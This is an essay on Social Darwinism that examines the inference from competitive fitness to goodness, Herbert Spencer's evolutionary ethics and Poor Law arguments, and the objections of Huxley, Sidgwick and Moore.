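# Social Darwinism and the inference from competitive fitness to goodness

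## Fitness, selection and the step from winning to being good

Social Darwinism is a label, used mostly by critics, for views that treat struggle and selection among people or groups as a guide to policy. Many of those views rest on the more general inference that whatever wins a competition, or whatever evolution tends toward, is better for that reason. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer made the best-known Victorian argument of this kind, and the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley and the Cambridge philosophers Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore attacked it. Versions of the inference have appeared ever since, most recently from accelerationists, who want to speed up the joint growth of technology and capitalism instead of steering it, and from people who think AI systems may or should take over from humans. Many of these writers claim less than their critics suppose, and much of the dispute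 is about what "fit" means.

### What selection needs

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when inherited differences affect how many copies or offspring each variant leaves. Textbooks summarize it as a short list of conditions, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compares several such lists. One, from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, requires that members of a population differ in some trait (variation), that offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated members (heredity), and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction).

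For example, if tall people have more children than short people, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average. If height did not run in families, the extra children of tall parents would be no taller than anyone else's, and the average would not change.

Lewontin's list of conditions does not require genes. Anything that copies itself, or that people copy, can meet the conditions if its variants differ in how fast their copies accumulate. This is why, as Godfrey-Smith notes, the conditions matter in debates about extending evolutionary principles to new domains such as cultural change. The list does not require improvement either. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, two types of organism, A and B, reproduce by splitting in two. Each organism leaves exactly two offspring, but an A splits after one day and a B after two. After ten days, a single A has 1,024 descendants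 and a single B has 32. Type A takes over because it reproduces faster, and it need not be better in any other way.

### Fitness is relative to rivals and to a place

Fitness is a variant's expected success at leaving copies in a given environment, relative to its rivals there.

Take the rivals. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, separate absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, from relative fitness, which concerns a variant's share of the next generation. In the simplest asexual case the rule is:

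next share = present share × (the variant's fitness ÷ the average fitness of the population)

A variant's share of a population grows whenever its fitness is above average, however low the average is. Suppose a population has 1,000 members of each of two variants, and that each member leaves an average of 0.9 surviving offspring in one variant and 0.5 in the other. After five generations, about 590 members of the first variant remain and about 31 of the second. The winning variant now makes up 95% of a population that has lost about two thirds of its members. Many standard models don't show this decline because they fix the population's size independently of fitness. Smith and colleagues consider this a real limitation, since the population in such a model never shrinks, no matter how low its fitness drops.

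The environment matters just as much. The same review gives the example of an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate this year or stay dormant in the soil. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a seed that germinates yields ten new seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while a dormant seed simply survives. In a good year, a type whose seeds all germinate multiplies tenfold, and a type that keeps half its seeds dormant multiplies five and a half times. Starting from equal numbers, the first type makes up 65% of the population after one good year and 77% after two. A drought then wipes it out, while the second type still has half its seeds in the ground. The first type is fitter in steady rain and the second is fitter in a climate with droughts, so which one is fitter depends on the climate.

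The word "expected" is needed because defining the fittest individuals as those that leave the most offspring, as some biologists have, turns "the fittest leave the most offspring" into an empty truth. Opponents of Darwin's theory have often used this against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a wide consensus among philosophers of biology that the solution is to treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fit animal can die childless in a landslide, just as a fragile glass may never break. On the simplest version, one organism is fitter than another in an environment if it is more likely than not to leave more offspring there. Philosophers have since found exceptions to that formula and built more elaborate ones. But on every version, the fitter competitor sometimes loses. A variant can win by luck, especially in a small population, so arguments from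 success can treat a win as evidence of fitness but not as proof.

### "Survival of the fittest"

Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in the October 1864 instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, as a restatement "in mechanical terms" of what Charles Darwin had called natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, promoted the phrase most energetically. In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, a letter to Darwin, he complained that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding "natural selection" because "selection" made them think of a selector. One reviewer had just accused Darwin of failing to see that natural selection, like a breeder's selection, needs an intelligent chooser constantly on watch. Wallace thought Spencer's term was "the plain expression of the facts", since nature kills off the worst placed more than it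 picks winners.

In *To A. R. Wallace 5 July 1866*, Darwin called Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" an "excellent expression" and promised to use it in his next book. His one grammatical complaint was that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb. He thought "natural selection" was by then too widely used to give up, and joked that its survival would depend on the survival of the fittest. In the fifth edition of the *Origin of Species* (1869), he added Spencer's phrase to the heading of the fourth chapter and at thirteen places in the text. Wallace went further, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, working through his own copy of the first edition to cross out "natural selection" and pencil the new phrase in the margin.

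The phrase "survival of the fittest" was meant to correct one misreading, but it soon led to another. The philosopher James Martineau took it to mean "survivorship of the better" and based an argument for a divine will on the difference between better and worse. In *Mr. Martineau On Evolution* (1872), Spencer replied that those words were Martineau's own. The law, he wrote, concerns those fittest to thrive under the conditions in which they live, and very often they survive because of what a human observer would call inferiority. He said he had chosen the word "fittest" for this reason. Spencer argued that size, strength and sagacity reduce fertility, so a species that does not need them gains by losing them. As evidence he cited parasites, many of which are degraded descendants of more complex animals and which, by his count, include more species than all other animals together. The passage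 is hard to reconcile with the view that Spencer equated survival with merit.

The phrase "survival of the fittest" still sounds like praise, and Huxley blamed the English language for this in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894). "Fittest" suggests "best", and "best" has a moral flavour. He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants left alive might be lichens and microscopic algae, and nobody would call that an advance. In everyday English a fit person is healthy or athletic, so readers have often taken the phrase to mean survival of the strongest. The superlative also suggests the highest rank on a single scale, when the biological term only compares the types present in one place. Darwin had added to the confusion in the *Origin* by describing natural selection as "favouring the good and rejecting the bad", where "good" means useful to the creature that has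 it.

### The inference written out

With the terms in place, the step from winning to being good looks like this:

1. A and B competed in some environment, and A came to outnumber or replace B.
2. Whatever outnumbers or replaces its rivals in an environment is fitter there than they are.
3. So A is fitter than B in that environment.
4. So A is better than B.

The first three lines are sound biology, except that line 2 needs a "probably" to allow for luck. Line 4 introduces the word "better", which appears in none of them, so the argument is valid only with the extra premise that what is fitter is better. People seldom state this premise, and the everyday meaning of "fittest" makes it easy to miss. Line 4 also drops the qualification "in that environment", without which line 3 doesn't hold. If line 4 kept it, the hasty plant would become better whenever it rained and worse whenever there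 was a drought.

A fifth line often follows, that we ought therefore to let A win or help it win. This requires a further premise about what people should do once they know that one thing is better than another. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that a conclusion about what ought to be does not follow from premises only about what is.

A quick way to test the missing premise is to substitute something unpleasant for A. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill the cubs already there, and this is probably an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* uses the case to argue that the fact that selection produced a trait implies nothing about whether the trait is good or worth encouraging. Even if men had a similar tendency for similar reasons, that would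 be no argument for living that way. The entry puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks otherwise, which seems right. Defenders of the inference have tried to meet that burden in at least four ways.

### Four ways to fill the gap

The boldest is the identity claim, that being good is the same thing as being fit, or as being more evolved. A proponent might say, "When we call one society better than another, all we mean is that it has evolved further." An identity allows no exceptions, so one clear case of something fit and bad would refute it, and the lions look like such a case. A defender can reply that killing the cubs is good after all, but then "good" no longer means what anyone else means by it. Moore later generalized objections of this sort into the charge that identifying goodness with some other property is a fallacy, which he named the naturalistic fallacy. The "more evolved"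 version has the additional problem that Darwinian theory gives the phrase no meaning, since even humans and tapeworms have been evolving for equally long.

The more modest indicator claim holds that competitive success is only reliable evidence of goodness, and that some other standard, such as happiness, settles what goodness is. For example, a bakery that has outlasted forty rivals probably bakes good bread. A single counterexample does little to weaken this claim, because reliable evidence can sometimes mislead. A critic has to show that success often or systematically fails to match the standard in the kind of competition at issue. Spencer's parasites are evidence of that sort against any general rule that survivors are the more highly developed. Defenders also have to name the standard so that others can check the indicator against it. The indicator adds little when the standard is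 easy to apply directly, as it is when someone can taste the bread.

According to the process claim, an outcome is justified because a free or fair competition produced it: "The old bakery's customers left of their own accord, so nobody can complain that it closed." Someone can make this claim without having an opinion about the bread, so showing that the winner is mediocre does not refute it. A critic can instead show that the contest was neither free nor fair, for example because the new bakery's owner had bribed the flour merchant, or argue that fair dealing among the competitors does not settle what they owe to people who never entered the competition but are harmed by it. Biology gives the process claim very little support, because natural selection has no rules to follow and the cubs did not agree to take part.

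The last argument is the inevitability claim, that an outcome will come whatever anyone does, so people should accept it or help it along. A Victorian might have said: "Machines will replace the hand weavers whatever Parliament does, so Parliament had better help the mill owners." This argument combines a forecast with advice, and it fails if either is wrong. The forecast may be false, or it may be true only in outline, leaving open the speed and terms of the change, which may be most of what the weavers care about. The advice may also be bad even if the forecast is right. Everyone dies, but very few people conclude from this that doctors should hasten death.

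A writer can hold several of these claims at once and can easily shift between them when challenged. Someone who began with "the fittest are the best" may respond to the lichen example by retreating to "the fittest are usually the best", which is a different claim and needs different evidence. Someone who cannot produce that evidence may argue instead that resistance is useless.

### Two claims that are easy to mistake for the inference

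Evolution may well explain why people have moral feelings. Natural selection plausibly favoured sympathy, loyalty to kin and resentment of cheats among ancestors who lived by cooperating, and scientists can study this without taking any view on how to live. *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls such work descriptive evolutionary ethics and distinguishes it from prescriptive evolutionary ethics, which appeals to evolution to justify or undermine moral claims. Huxley thought that proponents of an "ethics of evolution" were mostly describing how ethics evolved, and he believed they were on the right track about where moral feelings come from. But he argued that immoral feelings evolved too, so the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist".

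Some philosophers now draw the opposite moral from the explanation. Sharon Street has argued that selection favoured whichever moral beliefs helped our ancestors out-reproduce their neighbours, whether or not those beliefs were true. She thinks this history should worry anyone who holds that moral truths are independent of human attitudes, because evolved beliefs would match such truths only by coincidence. Her critics answer that people can reach moral conclusions by reasoning, as they do in mathematics, and that she overstates how far evolution fixed the content of what people believe. Neither side treats reproductive success as a reason to call a belief correct.

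The other claim is that competition is useful for some purpose people already accept. A plant breeder who wants drought-hardy wheat may sow a hundred strains in a dry field and keep whatever comes up. The breeder chose the purpose beforehand and set the conditions to suit it, so if the hardiest strain turns out to be poisonous, the breeder can throw it away without giving up any principle. Defences of market competition often have this form. For example, rivalry among bakers is worth having because it keeps bread cheap, and the defence no longer applies where it stops doing that. This claim is close to the indicator claim, and differs mainly in whether anyone has checked that the contest rewards the thing they want. The breeder has a reason to think that surviving in a dry field tracks hardiness. A person who infers that the largest firm in a market, or the most widespread custom, must be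 doing something right still has to show that the competition rewards what they value.

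## Herbert Spencer's case that more evolved conduct is better

Spencer told Martineau that the fittest are often not the best, but he did think that evolution moved in a good direction. He stated this view most fully in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He had planned the book as part of the last work in a long series on biology, psychology and sociology, but he published it early because he feared his health would fail before he reached it. He wrote that the rest of the series was subsidiary to the task of finding a scientific basis for right and wrong. Religion was losing its authority over morals, and he thought few things could be more disastrous than for the old code to die before a new one was ready.

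### What "more evolved" means

Spencer defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, which includes the acts of animals but excludes purposeless movements such as an epileptic's fit. He calls conduct more evolved the more ends a creature pursues and the better its acts achieve them. A microscopic water creature near the bottom of his scale swims at random, sometimes reaching food and sometimes getting eaten. A cod does a little better, though it has to lay a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself, cools off in rivers and brushes away flies with a branch.

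All this adjustment produces more life, which Spencer measures by multiplying its length by its breadth, the amount of activity going on at any one time. He includes breadth because an oyster, safe in its shell, may outlive a cuttlefish while doing far less. He gives no unit for breadth, so the multiplication is only a figure of speech, but he uses it to rank people as well as animals. He puts "civilized" above "savage" and "higher races" above "lower" ones. Because his evidence of higher rank includes mansions, clothes and traders' complicated dealings, the scale here mostly measures how closely a life resembles that of a prosperous Victorian.

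Being more evolved in this sense is different from being fitter. A cod that leaves two surviving young out of a million eggs replaces itself just as well as an elephant that leaves two out of a handful of calves. Spencer also argues that as long as one creature can achieve its ends only by defeating another's, the conduct of both "must remain imperfectly evolved". A hawk, for example, feeds its brood by killing small birds, and the small birds feed theirs by killing worms. In the most evolved conduct, people achieve their own ends without hindering anyone else and help others to achieve theirs. He infers that conduct can reach this limit only in "permanently peaceful societies".

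By Spencer's measure, needing to defeat B is a defect in A's way of life, so he does not argue that A is better than B because A defeated B. But he identifies the highest form of conduct by imagining what would make the total amount of life greatest, so the claim that evolution is heading toward it needs separate support.

### Why life also has to be pleasant

In chapter 3 Spencer takes "good" to mean well adapted to an end, since people call a knife good if it cuts and an umbrella bad if it lets in the rain. When people call conduct good, they mean that it preserves the person who acts, brings up children well or helps others to live. Conduct has become better at serving these ends throughout evolution, so he concludes that good conduct is the "relatively more evolved conduct". If he had stopped there, he would have been making the identity claim.

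Spencer then points out that calling life-preserving acts good assumes that life is worth having, which a pessimist denies. If existence is a misfortune, a law that makes people live longer deserves blame. But Spencer thinks optimists and pessimists both judge life by whether it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling". He defends this test by imagining familiar acts with their effects reversed. If having his pocket picked filled a man with joy and brightened his prospects, he argues, no one would count theft as a crime, and if nursing the sick always made their pain worse, no one would praise it. He concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

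These examples show that effects on happiness matter a great deal to moral judgement, but not that they are all that matters. Someone might still object to the pickpocket for taking things without permission.

Spencer's main argument is an indicator claim, in which happiness is the standard and evolved conduct is the guide to it. He identifies goodness with pleasure, not with evolution. Moore later accused him of confusing the two, and Spencer's wording gave Moore some excuse. In his summary of the chapter, Spencer says that the "ideal goal to the natural evolution of conduct" is also the ideal standard of conduct, and he returns to pleasure only afterwards. Anyone who read only that sentence would think the direction of evolution was itself the standard. Spencer half expected this, and he admits in the preface that he has given "abundant opportunity for misrepresentation" by drawing separately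 some conclusions that become untrue when readers take them in isolation.

Spencer also makes a version of the inevitability claim in chapter 10. He says that social life is remoulding human nature, and that progress towards the type suited to social life "cannot cease till it is reached". He mostly uses the forecast there to describe what people will one day enjoy, but he had earlier used a similar one to tell governments what to do about the poor.

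### How pleasure is supposed to track survival

In chapter 6, Spencer explains why more evolved conduct should be evidence of happiness. He defines pleasure as a feeling that a creature tries to keep and pain as one that it tries to get rid of. A species that enjoyed what injured it and avoided what fed it would soon die out. In the species that survive, pleasant feelings must therefore have accompanied, on average, acts that sustain life.

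Spencer adds that pleasure directly strengthens the body and pain weakens it. His evidence includes an experiment by the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who arranged for a dog's bile to drain outside its body. The bile flowed normally while Bernard petted the dog but stopped when he spoke to it angrily.

The drunkard and the honest man who works through exhaustion are awkward cases for this theory. Spencer replies that feelings lag behind circumstances, a mismatch he regards as temporary. People inherited emotions suited to hunting and raiding, but most now have to live by steady work and exchange. Because their societies also still go to war, human nature cannot adapt fully to either way of life. He thinks hunger and cold still guide people fairly well, and that it is mainly the emotions that mislead them.

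The argument from survival is good within its limits, but it concerns which acts feel good, not how much good feeling a life contains. A species could survive even if hunger and fear drove it all day and food brought only relief. Nearly all of the cod's million young die early, and even if each liked what was good for it, their short lives might contain more pain than pleasure. Spencer held that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain, and the survival argument doesn't show that it does. Selection also depends more on leaving offspring than on living long, so it can favour a pleasure that shortens life.

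Spencer expected the surplus of pleasure over pain to arise largely in the future. He believed people would come to enjoy whatever social life required of them, and he thought he could explain how.

### Practice that passes to children

The mechanism was the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an idea associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. On this theory, a creature passes on to its offspring the changes caused by using or neglecting its powers, so a blacksmith's children would be born with a tendency to develop stronger arms. Spencer also accepted natural selection. But the political theorist David Weinstein reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* that, in an 1886 essay, Spencer argued that inherited practice gradually took over from selection as mental and moral capacities developed.

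Spencer explained conscience as the inherited effect of ancestors' experiences. He thought that over many generations people learned that theft and violence bring misery. These experiences altered their nervous systems, and their children inherited the alterations, until descendants felt an aversion to theft without having had those experiences themselves. The sense of duty also contains a feeling of compulsion, which he traced to fear of rulers, gods and public opinion. He expected that feeling to fade as practice made good conduct pleasant, so he concluded that the sense of duty is "transitory", a claim he knew would startle most readers. A thoroughly honest man, he said, already pays what he owes with simple satisfaction and would be annoyed if something stopped him.

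By the same reasoning, Spencer expected people to become adapted to peace. He argued that any activity compatible with staying alive will become pleasurable if conditions keep requiring it. He thought rowing a boat was not naturally more enjoyable than reaping corn. People who lived by trade and cooperation for long enough would therefore come to enjoy the work and the consideration for others that such a life demands. Each generation would practise these habits and pass on a nature slightly better suited to them, so the population could improve without anyone dying out. War would spoil this process because it exercises the opposite feelings.

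Biologists have since rejected this mechanism. In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann argued that changes to the rest of the body do not alter the reproductive cells, and later work in genetics largely supported him. Some effects of a parent's environment reach the next generation or two, but biologists have found nothing like the steady build-up of moral habits that Spencer's argument required.

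Spencer's hedonism does not depend on the inheritance of acquired traits, because the arguments about pickpockets and nurses use no biology. His link between pleasure and survival does not depend on it either, since he derived it from the disappearance of badly adjusted species. But without such inheritance, he loses his reason for expecting human nature to keep improving. If selection works alone, kindness spreads biologically only when kind people, or groups of them, leave more descendants. Spencer did sometimes argue this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him saying that groups whose members restrain themselves tend "to survive and spread". However, competition between groups can reward hostility to outsiders as well as kindness within the group, and he wanted people to outgrow that combination. Teaching and law can also pass on good habits, much faster than the inheritance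 of acquired traits would have. But a single generation can abandon what it was taught, so culture does not guarantee that people will reach his end state.

### Equal freedom and the end of war

In *Social Statics* (1851), nearly thirty years before *The Data of Ethics*, Spencer set out the rule he thought a society should live by. Under this law of equal freedom, every man may do all that he wills as long as he does not infringe the equal freedom of any other man. Spencer derived particular rights from this law, such as those to life and liberty, and held that the state exists to enforce them.

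Spencer justified the rule by arguing that people become happy by using their own faculties and need room to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a letter of 1863 to John Stuart Mill, the leading utilitarian of the day, in which Spencer proposed to work out from "the laws of life and the conditions of existence" which kinds of action necessarily tend to produce happiness. He wanted people to obey the results as laws, without estimating the happiness or misery at stake each time. Mill also wanted general principles, but he replied that he could not accept that any of them were necessary, or that the practical conclusions drawn from them held without exception.

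The law of equal freedom brings Spencer close to the process claim. If two men have the same liberty and one prospers while the other fails, Spencer says that "with these results the state has no concern". But he did not think that everyone in the Britain of 1851 had the same liberty. He argued that all men had an equal right to the use of the earth and that landowners had robbed most people of it. He called relief for the poor "hush-money" that kept the victims quiet and delayed a remedy for the injustice. This argument gives little support to a defender of existing fortunes, though Spencer later gave up the idea of nationalizing land.

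Spencer expected history to move towards equal freedom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his sociology, growing populations crowd one another and fight, and war destroys societies that fail to unite under a strong command. The survivors are "militant" societies, organized by rank and obedience. The successful ones absorb their neighbours, settle down and trade, and contract gradually replaces command. Spencer called the resulting societies "industrial", meaning that they live by voluntary exchange, whether or not they have factories. In a final stage, government withers away and peaceful societies join an ever wider confederation. By the end of his life, Spencer was much less confident that industrial societies would avoid war.

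Spencer argues that sympathy can grow only as misery declines, because nobody could bear to feel all the suffering that now exists. As life improves, he expects people to take more and more pleasure in the happiness of others. Chances for self-sacrifice will eventually become so scarce that considerate people leave some for their friends, though fires, floods and shipwrecks will still provide a few. He calls conduct absolutely right only if it causes no pain to anyone, as when a healthy mother feeds a healthy baby. Until society reaches its final state, he thinks, people must usually settle for the "least wrong" course, and often nobody can tell which course that is.

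War complicates Spencer's case, since by his own account it built the large states in which peaceful habits could grow. An essay at Liberty Matters suggests calling this "Das Herbert Spencer Problem", because he condemns coercion absolutely in his ethics but seems to excuse it in his history. He answers in *The Data of Ethics* that the muddled morality of each age, part enmity and part friendship, is "approximately the best under the circumstances". Any government could excuse its coercion the same way, by claiming that the circumstances haven't changed yet.

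Spencer did not extend it to the wars and conquests of his own day. He mocks members of Parliament who pray to be forgiven as they forgive others and then vote to attack people who have done them no harm. He calls such expeditions "political burglary". He also scorns eight hundred militiamen from Fife who volunteered to serve abroad during the Franco-German war and let the government decide which side they would fight on. He attacks an unnamed author, evidently the historian Thomas Carlyle, for "worship of the strong man".

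### Poor relief and charity

Most readers who know Spencer only as a champion of ruthless competition know him from a few pages of *Social Statics* in which he attacks the Poor Law, under which parishes taxed householders to support the destitute. He begins with predators, which keep a herd healthy and, he says, happy by removing the old, the sick and the slow. He then applies the lesson to people, and describes the starvation of the idle and the "shoulderings aside of the weak by the strong" as "the decrees of a large, far-seeing benevolence".

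Spencer extends this argument to people who are not at fault. His examples include an artisan whose lack of skill no effort can overcome, a labourer too sick to compete, and widows and orphans left to struggle for their lives. He admits that this seems hard but argues that it serves humanity's interests. He writes that society is "constantly excreting its unhealthy, imbecile, slow, vacillating, faithless members", and that philanthropists who interfere will leave a curse to posterity. The philosopher Roderick Long recounts in Liberty Matters' *Spencer on Poverty* (2014) that Spencer, in a later chapter on public health, says of those too incomplete to live that "it is best they should die".

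Spencer argues that relief interferes with two processes, weeding out and training. It lets the reckless have more children, while the taxes that pay for it make the prudent put off having theirs. In his view, hardship trains people to work steadily and to give up a small pleasure now for a larger one later. Relief interrupts that training, so they must go through the pain again.

Rejecting the idea that the effects of practice are inherited badly weakens the second argument. Hardship may still teach the person who suffers it, but it does not make that person's children more prudent by nature. Poverty can then improve what people are born with only by weeding some people out through early death and childlessness, and only if inherited defects are what make people poor. Spencer had just argued that an injustice shut nine people in ten out from the land, which makes their poverty weak evidence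 of anything wrong with them.

Spencer denied that his reasoning also condemned private charity. He objected to careless giving, which had made begging such a trade that people hired out babies to beggars at ninepence a day, but he approved of "helping men to help themselves". He thought that victims of accidents or fraud deserved help, and so did people who failed because they lacked knowledge they could not have obtained. Even a spendthrift might be given another chance after a hard lesson.

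Spencer goes further and calls charity "essentially civilizing", because each kind act makes the giver a little kinder. He thinks a tax for poor relief has no such effect. He describes the ratepayer scowling at the collector, and the householder who might have listened to a beggar but sends him to the parish with a clear conscience. In his view, the Poor Law did much of its harm by leaving people's sympathy unexercised, when the future depended on it.

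Long notes that Spencer puts these qualifications immediately after the harsh passages, and says that critics who omit them are either dishonest or inexcusably sloppy. He also thinks Spencer's cold tone is partly to blame for Spencer's bad reputation. Both judgements are fair, but the argument has a problem even with the qualifications. A sick labourer fed by his neighbour survives and has children, just like one fed by the parish, so if his survival harms posterity, it does so in either case. Spencer can still object that the parish uses compulsion and does nothing for the giver's character, but neither objection concerns selection.

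Spencer's later writing is at least as harsh. In *The Data of Ethics*, he says that arrangements that to any considerable degree "shield inferiority from the evils it entails" work against the progress of life. He argues that capable creatures enjoy themselves more, so a rule that lets them multiply faster raises total happiness. In the 1884 essay *The Coming Slavery*, he complains of "swarms of good-for-nothings, fostered and multiplied by public and private agencies", so by then he was blaming some charities too. Liberty Matters also records his claim in that essay that the miseries of the poor were largely those of the "undeserving poor".

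### The liberal utilitarian reading

Weinstein thinks Spencer's usual reputation as a coarse Social Darwinist is quite wrong. Weinstein's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Spencer as a liberal utilitarian who, like Mill, made happiness the final standard and used strong individual rights to secure it. Contemporaries read Spencer this way too, and a German-language study of 1907 called him an evolutionary hedonist and "not an ethical evolutionist". Weinstein also warns against interpreting Spencer through what admirers such as Andrew Carnegie and William Graham Sumner made of him. In *Spencer, Herbert (1820–1903)* (2021), John Offer likewise calls it "ill-judged" to place Spencer within Social Darwinism at all.

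This reading is right about Spencer's standard of value. The third chapter of *The Data of Ethics* is hard to explain otherwise, and his writing about conquest and strong men shows that he did not worship strength.

Weinstein is less convincing about Spencer's harsh language. He attributes much of it to the anti-socialist polemic of *The Man Versus the State* (1884), which includes *The Coming Slavery*, and says that only scattered passages in two later works match it. But the pages on the Poor Law in *Social Statics* are at least as harsh. Spencer wrote them more than thirty years earlier, when he still wanted to take the land back from its owners, so a fear of socialism in old age cannot explain them.

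Being a utilitarian does not clear him of the charge of harshness either. "Far-seeing benevolence" is a utilitarian idea, since it accepts present suffering for the sake of greater happiness later. *Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?*, an essay at Libertarianism.org, defends him with the point he made to Martineau, that "fit" implies no approval. But he did use predictions about happiness to draw conclusions about what governments ought to do for people he considered unfit. Those predictions relied on inherited practice and on the belief that it is the defective who become poor.

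If rights may never give way, then respecting them must always produce the most happiness in the end, which Weinstein finds implausible. He also notes that in 1851 Spencer defended universal suffrage, an equal right to the earth and even a right to ignore the state, but later gave up all three. Spencer dropped the first two because he had come to think they did more harm than good, although he had told Mill that a moral science should replace this kind of weighing of consequences.

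If Spencer had judged poor relief in the same way, he would have had to reconsider it once there was evidence that it reduced misery without making later generations worse. He could still have opposed it, because he also held that a state violates its duty to people who have prospered when it takes from them to give to those who have not. That objection does not depend on a theory of evolution, and it would hold even if relief did no harm to later generations.

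## Huxley, Sidgwick and Moore: judging the outcome by a separate standard

The Victorian and Edwardian objections to evolutionary ethics were separate arguments, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others. Henry Sidgwick argued that the origin of a moral belief cannot show whether it is correct. Thomas Henry Huxley argued that the qualities which win a struggle for existence are often the ones a decent society has to restrain. G. E. Moore argued that goodness cannot be defined as something else, whether that is evolution or pleasure.

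### Sidgwick on the origin of moral beliefs

Sidgwick published before the other two, in the first issue of the philosophical journal *Mind* in January 1876. He accepted that the moral sense had evolved, but he could not see why many of his contemporaries thought this mattered a great deal for ethics. If the moral sense has a natural history, so does every moral principle that anyone has ever held, including those that contradict one another. For example, the belief that a man should avenge an insult and the belief that he should forgive it both have an evolutionary origin, so having one is no reason to prefer either belief.

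Some readers concluded that all evolved moral beliefs are suspect. Sidgwick replied that every human faculty evolved, so anyone who distrusts conscience on that ground must also distrust the reasoning that led to the theory of evolution. He added that it does not matter when a faculty appeared, since people grasped higher mathematics long after they had a conscience, yet are surer of mathematics than of almost anything else. This reply to the sceptics is weaker than his first point, because a modern sceptic such as Sharon Street can say that selection favoured true beliefs about cliffs and predators but had no similar tendency to favour true beliefs about duty.

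Sidgwick also asked which a man should obey when moral feeling conflicts with calculation, as when he feels that he must keep a promise but works out that breaking it would make people happier. Spencer and his followers claimed to have reconciled feeling and calculation, because they thought moral feelings had evolved as a means to general happiness. But the man could argue for trusting the feeling because it reflects the experience of countless generations, while his own calculation is unreliable. He could also argue that conscious reasoning is the latest stage of the same adaptation and ought to replace the cruder instinct. Both arguments appeal to evolution, and the history of the two faculties does not settle which is right.

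The same article examines Darwin's definition of the general good as the rearing of as many individuals as possible in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect. Sidgwick set the last clause aside because "perfect" already assumes some standard of what is good. That leaves little more than the capacity to survive and multiply, which he thought gave absurd results as a measure of goodness. Two equally numerous species would be about equally good. An ancient, simple species would generally be better than a recent, complex one because it has a longer record of survival. Great fertility would outweigh the finest moral and intellectual gifts. Sidgwick granted that a society must survive if its members are to live well, and that nothing else makes up for failing to survive, but he denied that every improvement increases a society's ability to survive.

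Sidgwick's own standard was the happiness of all sentient beings, which put him close to Spencer. He agreed that more complex creatures are, on the whole, probably happier, but he thought the connection was too loose to guide conduct, because a more intense life may be intensely painful. Development in a society can also make its members' lives worse. The division of labour makes society as a whole more varied, but it makes each worker's day narrower and more monotonous. Sidgwick therefore thought that experienced pleasure was often a better test of real development than development was of future pleasure.

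### Huxley's garden

Huxley had spent thirty years insisting that human beings are part of nature, so his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in May 1893 startled people. The philosopher Andrew Seth wrote that year, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, that its conclusion had the air of "something like a palinode", a formal recantation. But the change was less sudden than it looked. The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (2015) prints a passage from five years before the lecture in which Huxley said that society differs from nature in "having a definite moral object". David Goslee, in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, describes a longer shift, from Huxley's early belief that evolution and social progress converge to his later belief that nature is alien to human welfare.

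In the lecture Huxley contrasted two processes. The "cosmic process" is the whole course of natural change, which among living things works largely through the struggle for existence. The "ethical process" is the growth of sympathy into conscience, which binds people into societies and limits the struggle among them. Huxley said that social progress means checking the cosmic process at every step, with the aim of fitting as many people as possible to survive.

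Huxley's best illustration comes from the Prolegomena, an essay he added in 1894. From his window in Sussex, he could see downland where grasses, weeds and gorse had competed for thin soil since before the Romans came. Their survival showed they were the fittest to survive there. A few years earlier, someone had walled off a patch, cleared it and planted flowers, fruit and vegetables, many of them from distant countries. These plants did well only because a gardener looked after them. If the gardener left, the wall would decay, animals would trample the beds and the despised native weeds would choke the exotic plants, until after a century or two little remained except foundations.

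On the open down, plants multiply without limit, and frost, drought and crowding kill those that do not suit the conditions. A gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants by limiting their numbers, giving them room and food, and sheltering them from frost. The gardener's standard is usefulness or beauty, and a plant can meet it perfectly even if it could not survive a winter unaided.

Huxley adds that improvement can continue after the struggle ends, which answers the common worry that everything must stagnate without ruthless competition. Living things can change as long as they vary and pass on their variations, and struggle is only one way of selecting among them. Gardeners, for example, turned wild kale into cabbage by keeping the plants they liked and destroying the rest.

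Huxley opposed the selective breeding of human beings. He thought people would never be intelligent enough to pick out the fittest, and he expected that those who got used to contemplating the removal of the weak would lose the sympathy on which society depends. He also wondered whether people who talked freely about the unfit had ever considered their own history, since he thought most people could remember an occasion or two when they might easily have become unfit themselves.

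Huxley also doubted Spencer's claim that poverty weeds out the unfit. He estimated that at most one person in twenty lived in anything like a struggle for existence, and those people had children before hardship killed them. He compared this to a sheep breeder who picks out the worst fifty of a thousand, leaves them on a barren common until the weakest starve, and then returns the survivors to the flock. He thought even that comparison was too kind to the theory, because many of the poor are neither the weakest nor the worst. The generosity admired in a rich man, for example, can make a poor man a pauper. A society can usefully copy the gardener's other task by improving the conditions in which people grow up.

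Huxley extends his garden comparison to a shipload of English colonists landing in a country like eighteenth-century Tasmania. He imagines an administrator who protects the settlement by "thoroughly extirpating and excluding the native rivals, whether men, beasts, or plants". By 1894, British settlement had killed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal people through violence and disease. Huxley describes the policy, without objecting to it, as what a consistent gardener would do. His example shows that a standard can be separate from success in the struggle for existence, but leaves open whether the standard is good and whom the settlement should include.

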